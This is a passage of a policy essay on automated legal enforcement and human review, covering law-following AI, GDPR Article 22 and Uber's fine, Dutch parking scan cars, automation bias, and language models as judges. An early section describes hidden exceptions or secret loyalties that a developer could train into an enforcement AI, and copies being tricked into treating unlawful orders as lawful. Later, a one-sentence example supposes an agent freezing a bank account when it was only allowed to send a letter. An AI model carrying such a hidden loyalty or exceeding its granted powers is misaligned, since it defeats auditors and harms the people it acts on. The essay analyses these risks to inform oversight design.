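Machines could perhaps refuse illegal orders in people's place. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which will break the law out of loyalty to the people they work for. They consider obedience to the law especially important for agents that exercise government power. Kolt describes a broader field, legal alignment, which also aims to make AI systems respect the values that keep legal institutions legitimate.

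An automated enforcer that follows the law could in principle be a better safeguard than a police force. Nobody can threaten its family or offer it a promotion, and every copy would refuse the same unlawful order. But the copies would also share their mistakes, so anyone who found a way to trick one into treating an order as lawful could do the same to all of them.

An automated enforcer would also carry out lawful orders that a decent person might refuse. The police who arrested Rosa Parks were enforcing segregation laws that the courts had not yet struck down, and a law-following machine would probably have enforced them too. A government that controls the legislature can change the law before it gives the order. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. After that, a system that followed German law would have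 been little protection against his government.

The designers must also decide whose reading of the law the system follows. Suppose a president's lawyers say that an order to cut off benefits is legal and his opponents say it is not. If the system follows the lawyers' reading, thousands of people may lose their benefits before a court rules. If it waits for the ruling, it loses much of the speed that was a reason to automate.

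Somebody then has to check that the system does refuse. Whoever controls the training could remove the refusals later, or add a hidden exception that testers would struggle to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties. An audit is of little use unless the auditors can see how the developer trained the system and confirm that the government is running the version they examined. They also need protection from dismissal by the officials they are checking. Chips like those that Petrie and colleagues propose might help prove which version is running.

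The auditors may themselves rely on AI. Günther warns in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that as AI takes over more of lawmaking and compliance, the regulation of AI comes to depend on AI as well. If the auditors' model came from the same developer as the enforcer, it might have the same hidden loyalty.

A country could require several institutions, such as a court and a committee that includes the opposition, to approve any change to the system. This would bring back people who can refuse, but they would decide only on rule changes, not on each order. There would be few of them, so a government that wanted to misuse the system would try to control who appoints them.

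## The middle position: automate some steps and keep the decision or the appeal human

Most current law restricts automated sanctions according to their severity. It allows more automation when a sanction is mild and easy to reverse, and requires more human involvement when it is severe or lasting. Under this approach, a machine may issue a parking fine by itself, but a person should review the case before a machine cuts off somebody's income.

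The case for a human decision before a penalty depends on how much harm a wrong penalty does before anyone corrects it, so a fast appeal can partly replace that decision. Suppose 2% of suspensions from work are wrong, and each suspended worker loses €100 a day. If an appeal takes ten days, a wrong suspension costs €1,000, which averages €20 across all suspensions. A human check that catches half the mistakes would save an average of €10 per suspension, so it is worth doing if it costs €5. If an appeal took only one day, the same check would save just €1.

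### Article 22

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A fine meets the first condition, and losing the account through which someone earns a living meets the second.

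Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate such a decision: if it must do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not expressly require them to include human review. The British law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) makes the same distinction.

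The default is therefore a human decision before the sanction, and the exceptions allow human review to come afterwards instead. The exceptions also give governments more room than companies, because a state can pass a law to authorise its own automated decisions. For example, the Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets organisations automate decisions they need to make to fulfil a legal duty or carry out a public task, as long as the decisions aren't based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict what someone is like. A penalty based on a single measurement fits that condition much better than one based on a fraud score.

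A separate EU directive covers police and prosecutors who deal with criminal offences. It allows solely automated decisions against a person only if a law authorises them and gives that person at least a right to human intervention.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems easy to avoid by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

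The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to question, since SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

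The same reasoning could apply to penalties. If a benefits office stops payments to nearly everyone whose fraud score is above 90, the score may count as the decision, even though an official signs each letter. The Court did not say how often an official would have to depart from the score before it would no longer count as the decision.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest test of Article 22 so far concerns Uber drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low.

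A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, collected complaints from 171 Uber drivers and took them to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The case then went to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

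CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the regulator considered the suspensions and removals solely automated because no human took part in them. It found that they significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (PPC Land, *dutch regulator fines uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

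Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that it had never automated permanent removals, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that a person reviewed each case before a suspension became permanent. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were involved, citing 126 removed in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also told the Associated Press that it had ended the policies years ago and that drivers can appeal (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026).

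The figure of 126 is a poor guide to how many drivers lost income, because it covers one year out of five and leaves out every temporary suspension. The Dutch authority has not published its own total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

Uber may be right about permanent removals, but it does not appear to deny that software suspended drivers temporarily. The appeal may therefore depend partly on whether losing a few days' income is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Uber could also argue that it needed automatic suspensions to perform its contracts, but it would then have to show that drivers could have a human review their suspensions. The claim that it needed them is also weaker now that, according to the regulator, Uber has stopped the violations and still runs the service.

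Adding an employee to the process would not necessarily have been enough. In a separate 2023 case, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled in favour of several drivers whom Uber had dismissed over suspected fraud, because it considered the role of Uber's staff little more than symbolic.

No court had given a final ruling on Uber's appeal against the fine by 8 October 2026, and Mills & Reeve still described the fine as under appeal in November. A court could still reduce or annul it. Close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or was under challenge, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land. Uber is also contesting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

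The rule behind the fine may change before the case ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Member states seem to have resisted this change. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to be missing from an early compromise text in the Council, where governments negotiate. The Council has since agreed its position on the wider package, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

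### Where other laws put the human

Other laws vary in whether a person must decide before the sanction or only review it afterwards.

| Law | Who must follow it | Human decision before the sanction | Human review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Most organisations in the EU | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Platform Work Directive | Work platforms in the EU, such as Uber | Yes, for any suspension or removal | Yes, on request |
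| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Canadian federal departments | Only if the impact is high | Depends on the programme |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms in the EU | No | Yes, if the user complains |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Most organisations in the UK | No, for most data | Yes, on request |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Larger businesses | Only if the person opts out | Yes, if the business refuses opt-outs |
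| Colorado's rules, from January 2027 | Businesses | No | Yes, where practicable |
| AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Makers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | Not in every case | No general right |

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the strictest of these. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes this as a ban on firing by algorithm. The rule would cover even the brief fraud suspensions that Uber defends. But EU directives normally need national laws to take effect, and most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers will have to wait for them. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók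 védelmét* (2026).

Canada's directive follows the middle position most literally. A department that wants to automate a decision fills in a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with minor, brief and reversible effects, and Level IV covers those with very serious and permanent effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for outside review and explanations.

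This makes the amount of human involvement depend on a form that the department completes about its own project. Reporting measures to reduce the risk can lower the score, so a system that starts at 55%, in Level III, can drop to Level II and no longer need a human decision. That may be sensible if the measures work, but it gives officials a reason to describe them generously.

The Digital Services Act requires an online platform that suspends an account to tell the user why and whether it used automated means. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Those staff work for the platform, so the Act also lets users go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform does not have to follow that body's decisions, which limits how much the independent review achieves.

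The British law of 2025 is looser than Article 22 because it lets a company automate a significant decision on the basis of its legitimate interests. The company must still tell people about the automation and let them contest the result with a human reviewer. Mills & Reeve therefore warn that Uber's old process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK.

Rules from California's privacy regulator cover important decisions about work, credit, housing, education and health care, including the suspension or dismissal of workers. A company can let people opt out of the automated decision, or it can refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. Many companies will probably prefer appeals, because only people who lose have a reason to use them. Colorado's rules also provide for human review after an adverse decision.

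The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for dismissing workers and for withdrawing public benefits. Whoever uses such software must assign trained people who can understand its output, override it and stop it. The Act does not generally require them to approve each case, so letting them veto the software's decisions might be enough. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards were late. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. The Act probably does not cover a speed camera that applies one fixed test, because it is not an AI system as the Act defines one, but Article 22 applies to any automated decision about a person, however simple the program.

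### Separate judges and provisional sanctions

A legislature can also make automation safer by giving detection and judgment to different bodies. In England, a council that issues a parking penalty first considers the driver's objection itself. If it rejects the objection, the driver can appeal for free to an independent adjudicator and does not have to pay while the appeal is pending. A council could replace its wardens with software and leave the adjudicator in place.

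German fines for minor offences work in a similar way. The recipient has two weeks to object, and the fine cannot be enforced until the objection has been resolved, by a court if necessary. The Dutch system is harsher because a driver has to pay a deposit before going to a judge.

Suspending payment helps people who cannot afford to pay a wrong fine and wait for a refund. It also gives guilty drivers a reason to appeal, because it delays payment. English councils discourage this by halving the penalty for drivers who pay within 14 days, but the discount also discourages innocent drivers from appealing. Suppose the penalty is £70, or £35 if paid early. A driver who thinks she has a 40% chance of winning would expect to pay £42 on average if she appealed, so she does better to pay £35 early, even if she did nothing wrong. She can expect to save money by appealing only if she thinks her chance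 of winning is above 50%.

Provisional sanctions suit cases where waiting would be dangerous. They take effect at once but end after a fixed period unless a human confirms them. Similarly, an American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days. Under *Goss v. Lopez*, a school can remove a dangerous student immediately and hold the hearing soon afterwards. The proposed AI chips would have the opposite default, since they would stop working unless somebody renewed their licence.

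Whether a provisional sanction is justified depends on how much harm it does, and how much it prevents, before a human reviews the case. Suppose Uber's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and a human reviews their cases a day later. Of these drivers, 900 are each cheating passengers out of €30 a day, and 100 are innocent and earn €100 a day. If they all keep working until the review, passengers lose €27,000. If the software suspends them all at once, the innocent drivers lose €10,000, which Uber could repay. Immediate suspension does less harm in this case. If half of the flagged drivers were innocent, it would do more, costing the innocent drivers €50,000 to save passengers €15,000.

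A low rating is much less urgent than suspected fraud. Ratings build up over many trips, and a rude driver who works one more day does passengers little harm. Uber could therefore have waited for a human decision, which makes automatic removal for low ratings harder to defend than automatic suspension for suspected fraud.

A duty to repay lost earnings would improve provisional suspensions further. It would make them more reversible and give the platform a financial reason to make fewer mistakes and review cases quickly.

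### Too slow or a formality

Supporters of full automation object that these arrangements bring back the delays automation was supposed to remove. A platform that suspends 1,000 accounts a day and spends ten minutes on each review needs about 21 reviewers working eight hours a day. If it has only ten, they can review 480 cases, and the other 520 suspensions either lapse or last longer. Fraudsters can exploit the lapses by opening more accounts than the reviewers can handle, while provisional suspensions that last until a reviewer is free gradually become ordinary sanctions.

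AI agents make the difficulty worse because they can do serious damage before anyone reads the first alert. A provisional block is a reasonable answer, since software can stop the agent immediately and a person can decide later whether to keep the block. It works less well where a short interruption does lasting harm, for example if the agent was running a company's payroll on the day wages were due.

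Opponents of automation worry instead that the human part will become a formality. A right of appeal helps only people who know about it and have time to use it. PPC Land cites survey research by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Human approval beforehand does not require the affected person to act, but it can also be a formality, as it was when an ICE official ended the students' records in bulk. People who regard a human decision as a moral right would not accept such approval as a decision.

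Regulators have tried to define what a real human decision involves. In a March 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the software and must use that power when a case calls for it. California's rules also require reviewers to know how to interpret the output and to consider other relevant information.

A regulator can easily check whether a reviewer has the authority to disagree with the software, but it is much harder to check whether she uses it when she should. If the software is right in 99 cases out of 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time, and a careless one who signs everything will agree 100% of the time. A regulator that looks only at how often they agree can hardly tell them apart. It would have to find the cases where the software was wrong and see what the reviewer did.

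## How many automatic penalties are wrong, and whether human reviewers catch them

A human reviewer protects people only if she catches the system's mistakes. The number of mistakes is hard to measure because some people who receive a wrong penalty pay it. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Dutch parking enforcement, where software finds suspected offenders and an officer approves every fine.

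### Dutch scan cars

A scan car drives through a paid parking zone, using its cameras to read the number plates of parked cars. Software looks up each plate in a national register of parking rights. If it finds no permit or payment, it sends the plate number and photos to an enforcement officer. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour.

In *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), the Dutch data protection authority examined the use of scan cars to enforce parking rules. It questioned ten municipalities in late 2024, and the nine that used scan cars answered. It scaled up their figures by population to the country's 40 largest municipalities, and estimates that scan cars there make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines. Drivers object to 500,000 to 750,000 of these fines and win in 300,000 to 450,000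 cases, so municipalities annul about 10% of all the fines.

These are rough estimates from a small sample. The two big cities in the study issued far more fines per resident than most of the smaller places, so scaling up by population could easily give an estimate that is too high or too low. The 10% may also include some correct fines, because a few municipalities counted fines they had cancelled for other reasons.

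Even so, 10% is about five times the share of Dutch traffic fines that end in annulment. It is also twice the 5% that Coglianese and Lehr suggested as a rough limit for imposing a loss without a prior hearing.

### Two ways to count errors

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a system wrongly flags. The false discovery rate is the share of penalties that are wrong. A system can have a very low false positive rate and still impose a large share of its penalties on innocent people.

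Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens illustrates this with average figures from the nine municipalities. Out of 1,000 scans, 11 lead to fines. Two of the fined drivers object, and one of them wins. If one more driver was wrongly fined but didn't object, two of the 11 fines were wrong.

The other 989 drivers got no fine, so 991 of the 1,000 were innocent and two of those were fined. The false positive rate is 2 ÷ 991, or about 0.2%, which sounds excellent. But at two wrong fines per 1,000 scans, 370 million scans would produce about 750,000 wrong fines a year. The false discovery rate is

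2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

The study's figure is 15%, apparently from dividing 750,000 by a rounded total of 5 million fines. At 11 fines per 1,000 scans, 370 million scans would produce about 4.1 million fines, which would again make the rate 18%.

This calculation assumes that one wrong fine went uncontested. With none, the false discovery rate would be 9%, and with three it would be 36%. A municipality can estimate how many wrong fines go uncontested only by investigating a random sample of uncontested fines. If about 10% of them were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would give the rate to within roughly two percentage points. Investigators would have to contact the drivers, because the photos may not show what went wrong.

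The false discovery rate can also rise when enforcement succeeds. Suppose six of the nine real offenders start paying for parking because of the scan cars. If the system still makes two mistakes per 1,000 scans, it now issues five fines, of which 40% are wrong. An honest driver is no more likely to be fined than before, but an official who looks at a fine has much less reason to believe it is correct.

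### Why accurate plate reading is not enough

Reading a plate identifies the car but does not establish that the driver should have paid. Yet municipalities often treat the accuracy of their plate readers as a measure of how accurate their fines are, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

For example, a driver may be allowed to stop without paying while he unloads a car or waits for a passenger. A disabled person's parking card is a piece of paper behind the windscreen, and it belongs to the person, so the register does not automatically link it to a number plate. Some drivers pay but enter the wrong plate number in the parking app. The register can also be out of date because of a computer fault. In all these cases, the software can read the plate correctly and still flag someone who did nothing wrong or made an innocent mistake.

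One fault can lead to several fines. A resident told the municipality about a new number plate, but the municipality did not save the change properly, and the resident soon had nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp. An officer on foot used to leave the ticket under the windscreen wiper, but a fine from a scan car arrives by post or online, often days later. More fines can build up before the driver hears about the first, as with the commuter's speeding fines.

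Parking is harder to automate than speeding because a speed camera measures the offence itself, whereas a scan car infers it from a missing database entry.

### What the officers see

An officer had approved every wrong fine reported in DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), although the article attributes the errors to the technology.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives inconsistent figures for how nine municipalities organise this review. In the main text of its report, it lists four that review entirely remotely, three that combine remote and on-site review, and two that always send an officer to the car. In the appendix, it lists five as remote, four as hybrid and none that always send an officer.

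In the remote model, officers sit in a closed office and look at photos of the car alongside the plate number the software read. They often also see the car's registered colour and model and any earlier fines. They then choose whether to impose a fine. Their employers set no time limit, but the study cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that officers judge dozens of images a minute, which at 30 a minute would mean two seconds for each.

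In the hybrid model, an officer who is unsure can send a colleague to look at the car. In the on-site model, an officer goes to the car, checks the register again and decides there. A June 2026 entry in the Dutch algorithm register on Overheid.nl describes a municipality that works this way, deciding on a fine only after a physical inspection. A visit also lets a driver who is still there explain himself before the penalty, which is a simple kind of hearing.

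The on-site model should produce fewer wrong fines, but the study doesn't report a separate error rate for each model. It also doesn't report how many of the software's flags officers reject, so it is unclear how many wrong fines the officers prevent.

The municipalities' data were also too incomplete to compare scan cars with earlier enforcement, so they do not establish the study's conclusion that scan cars have sharply increased the share of fines that are wrong. The number of wrong fines has probably risen, because the cars check far more vehicles, but officers on foot also made mistakes, and nobody knows how many.

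### Limiting the damage

Some of the remedies that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends would work even if officers kept missing mistakes. One is a circuit breaker, an automatic limit that stops fines from piling up and often brings in a person to investigate. One municipality allows at most one fine a day per car. In another, the third fine alerts an employee, who then follows a set procedure.

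The limit is useful only if it is low. One big city allows up to five fines a day, but only one in the same place. A car that moved around could collect 15 fines in under three days. At the legal maximum of €78.80 each, its owner would owe €1,182 within two weeks.

Another remedy is a "night run", in which the software checks the register again the following night. If a payment was missing because of a temporary fault, it may have appeared by then. For this kind of mistake, the automatic check is probably better than a human reviewer, because an officer who looks at the photo in the afternoon cannot tell that the register is out of date.

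Municipalities can also suspend the duty to pay while they consider an objection. Only two of the nine did so in January 2025, though several others have since. Suspension makes a wrong fine easier to undo, but it doesn't help drivers who never object.

A member of parliament asked the government whether so many errors made it necessary for a person to check each fine before it was issued. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, replied in *Onterechte parkeerboetes door scanauto's* (2026) that the municipalities in the study already had human checks, and that such checks do not rule out mistakes. He called the use of scan cars a local matter and declined to call the municipalities to account. He added that drivers get their money back if their fine is annulled on objection or appeal.

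### Automation bias

One explanation for the officers' mistakes is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks this bias could make wrong parking fines more common, but it did not test whether the officers were biased in this way.

Experiments suggest that people often make poor use of a machine's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which participants read case files about defendants awaiting trial and made decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' bail estimates, which assumed that the algorithm itself decided who was released.

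Ben Green later reviewed the wider evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm by giving governments a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and by making vendors and policymakers less accountable for the damage algorithms cause. If he is right, an agency should test whether its reviewers catch mistakes before it relies on their review.

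More recent work suggests that the problem depends heavily on who does the reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited people online for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants had little reason to be careful and tended to rush to complete more tasks. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker bias, or none. The sample of studies is small, and they differ in other ways, including task difficulty.

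*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Both groups identified aircraft with advice from an AI system. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Military training may explain the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in age, education and motivation. The experiment also measured the opposite mistake, ignoring correct advice. In enforcement, a reviewer who accepts a false flag penalises an innocent person, and one who ignores a correct flag lets an offender go.

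On this evidence, Dutch parking officers should be less prone to automation bias than people recruited online, because they are doing their real job. But an officer who judges dozens of images a minute works much like an online participant who rushes through as many tasks as possible.

Many of the wrong fines may have causes other than bias. If a photo does not show that the driver is unloading, even a sceptical officer who studies it for ten minutes could approve the fine. So the 10% annulment rate does not show that the officers were careless.

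### Phone cameras in Queensland

Human reviewers in Queensland, Australia, rejected most of the cases that software flagged in 2024, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Roadside cameras photograph drivers, and image-recognition software checks the photographs for people holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly.

| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Share passed on to the next stage |
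|---|---|---|
| Software assesses photos | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Vendor's staff review the flags | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Two people at the state revenue office review each case | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

Staff at the company that runs the cameras removed about 95% of the flags. The revenue office then rejected 17% of the rest, so about four flags in every 100 led to a fine.

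A system without reviewers would presumably have fined fewer than 2.6 million innocent people, because the state would have set the software to flag only the clearest photos. It would also have missed more offenders. Human review lets Queensland look for those offenders without fining everyone the software suspects. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the large number of reviews also lets staff check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

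The audit did not measure how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong, and the total includes fines the state later withdrew. The audit shows that the reviewers stopped a very large number of false flags, but not how many they missed. The auditors also found that the transport department had not yet fully assessed the system's ethical risks.

Several differences from the Dutch system could explain why Queensland's reviewers reject so many flags. A photo of a driver holding a phone shows the offence itself, so a reviewer has most of what she needs to judge it. Most flags are also false, so the vendor's staff cannot get into the habit of approving everything. They might start rejecting everything instead, but that would mostly benefit guilty drivers.

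The second review is also valuable because a different organisation does it. The revenue office rejected about 23,000 cases that the vendor's staff had approved. The transport department checks every week that the software's results match human assessments. Drivers can still contest a fine in court.

### Time to look

Review takes time, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output, expresses the limit as

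V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of cases, L is the time a proper review of one case takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. If software doubles the number of cases and the agency hires nobody, reviewers have half as much time for each case. The paper cites research on patent examiners, who have less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A rushed parking officer may similarly approve more fines.

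An agency may not notice that its reviews are getting worse, because it records only the mistakes its reviewers catch, and that number can fall while wrong penalties rise. Suppose software flags 100,000 cases, 10,000 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. The agency records 5,000 mistakes and imposes 5,000 wrong penalties. The next year the software flags 200,000 cases, 20,000 of them wrongly, and the overworked reviewers catch only 20% of the mistakes. The agency now records 4,000 mistakes and imposes 16,000 wrong penalties.

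Dutch municipalities could probably afford to have officers spend more than two seconds on a photo. If an hour of an officer's time costs €40, a one-minute check costs 67 cents and a 15-minute visit to the car costs €10, compared with a fine of up to €78.80. The cost per fine would be higher, since officers also have to review flags they reject.

### Information that the software did not have

Giving reviewers more time helps little unless they also have new information to examine. The Dutch study recommends giving officers as much extra information as possible and sending them to the car more often. Even a small addition, such as the make and colour of the car registered to the plate, can help. If the software reads the plate of a red Volkswagen but the photo shows a blue Toyota, the officer knows that the software may have misread the plate.

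Software can supply some of this information. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people review default judgments, in which a court rules for the party that sued because the other side did not respond. Many requirements have to be met first. In a debt case, for example, the company that sues may have to prove that it owns the debt. People who used the tool were more accurate than people who worked alone and took 24% to 34% less time, depending on the requirement, although the time saving was not statistically significant for two requirements.

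This result is more encouraging than Green and Chen's, perhaps because reviewers could check whether the passages the tool cited supported its answers. A risk score gives them nothing comparable to check. The tasks also differed, since a reviewer can read a document to see whether it contains the required proof but cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend.

### The power to say no

A reviewer who spots a mistake must also be willing and able to stop the penalty. ICE staff had sorted the foreign students' database entries by outcome, but students whose cases a court had dismissed still lost their records, so better information alone would not have protected them.

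The experiments provide less evidence about reviewers' authority than about their time and information. None of the studies above compared reviewers who had the power to stop a penalty with reviewers who did not. But the choices an agency gives its reviewers matter. An officer who can only choose between "fine" and "no fine" has to guess when a photo is unclear. In the hybrid model, the officer can send someone to look. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that an organisation's emphasis on efficiency can make human review worse, even if officers are formally free to take their time.

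An agency could test whether its reviewers catch wrong penalties by secretly mixing cases it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. If an officer approves 40 of 50 such cases, she is missing 80% of the mistakes. The agency could then give her more time or better photos and repeat the test. It should also include cases in which the photo appears to show a violation but the driver was entitled to park. If even the most careful officers approve those, the agency needs to send someone to the car or hear from the driver before it imposes the fine.

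## Whether AI agents can apply rules and stay within their powers

An AI agent that replaced an enforcement officer would have to judge cases correctly and stay within its authority. It might do one without the other. For example, it might correctly conclude that a claimant had lied about her income, then freeze her bank account when it was only allowed to send her a letter.

### Coding a speed limit

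Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti found in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) that even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that compared a car's speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They all used the same speeds, logged by a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, and the same list of limits along the route.

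One group had to follow the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, along with a spoken briefing about it.

*Strict-ish liability?*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, describes programs that students wrote to issue speeding tickets. For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs by students who had to follow the letter of the law were particularly likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. Giving students a specification made their programs more alike, but the results still differed.

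The programs differed because the students had to settle questions that the law left open. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a car spends ten minutes at 52 km/h where the limit is 50, apart from three seconds at 49 partway through. Three programs could all compare these readings with the limit correctly and still issue different numbers of tickets. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 597. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as an offence issues two, but would have issued only one if the driver had never slowed down. One that tolerates an excess of up to 5 km/h issues none.

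The data also showed that the car went over the limit on hilly roads even when the driver had set the cruise control to the limit, so some tolerance might be fair.

The students had no legal training, so a professional team would probably do better. But the third group's programs did not all agree either, even though the group worked from a specification that a lawyer had approved. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers suggested that a committee set standards for such software and that the code be open to inspection. When they asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, almost all said no, and one said yes on the condition that she could add a secret exception for herself.

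Officials sometimes change a clear rule to suit the machine that enforces it. In baseball, a pitch that the batter lets pass is a strike if the ball goes through an imaginary box above home plate. The rulebook defines the height of this box by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees. Major League Baseball's automated system instead checks a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, and sets its top and bottom as percentages of the batter's height. A ball that clips the front corner of the box can therefore be a strike under the rulebook but not under the automated system. *Inside Baseball* (2026) calls this gap between the rule and its enforcement deliberate. The gap does little harm in baseball because the players all know about it, but a driver may not know how a traffic camera's software counts offences.

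### Language models as judges

An AI agent could read the law itself instead of relying on a programmer's version of it. To test how well language models do this, researchers have given them cases that human judges decided in earlier experiments.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point) or departed from it. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, although only precedent should have mattered. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the original experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like a judge by changing its instructions,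 but did not succeed.

Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so chance may explain part of the judges' result. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a case that 61 federal judges had decided. In the case, a driver has an accident that injures a friend in the car, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so the evidence that sympathy sways judges is mixed.

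The judges' score of 52% is hardly better than tossing a coin. However, no real person stood to lose anything, and it is less clear under a standard than under a rule that only one answer is correct. The result also shows why agreement with judges is a poor measure of a model. If there are two possible outcomes, a model that is always right will agree with these judges only 52% of the time.

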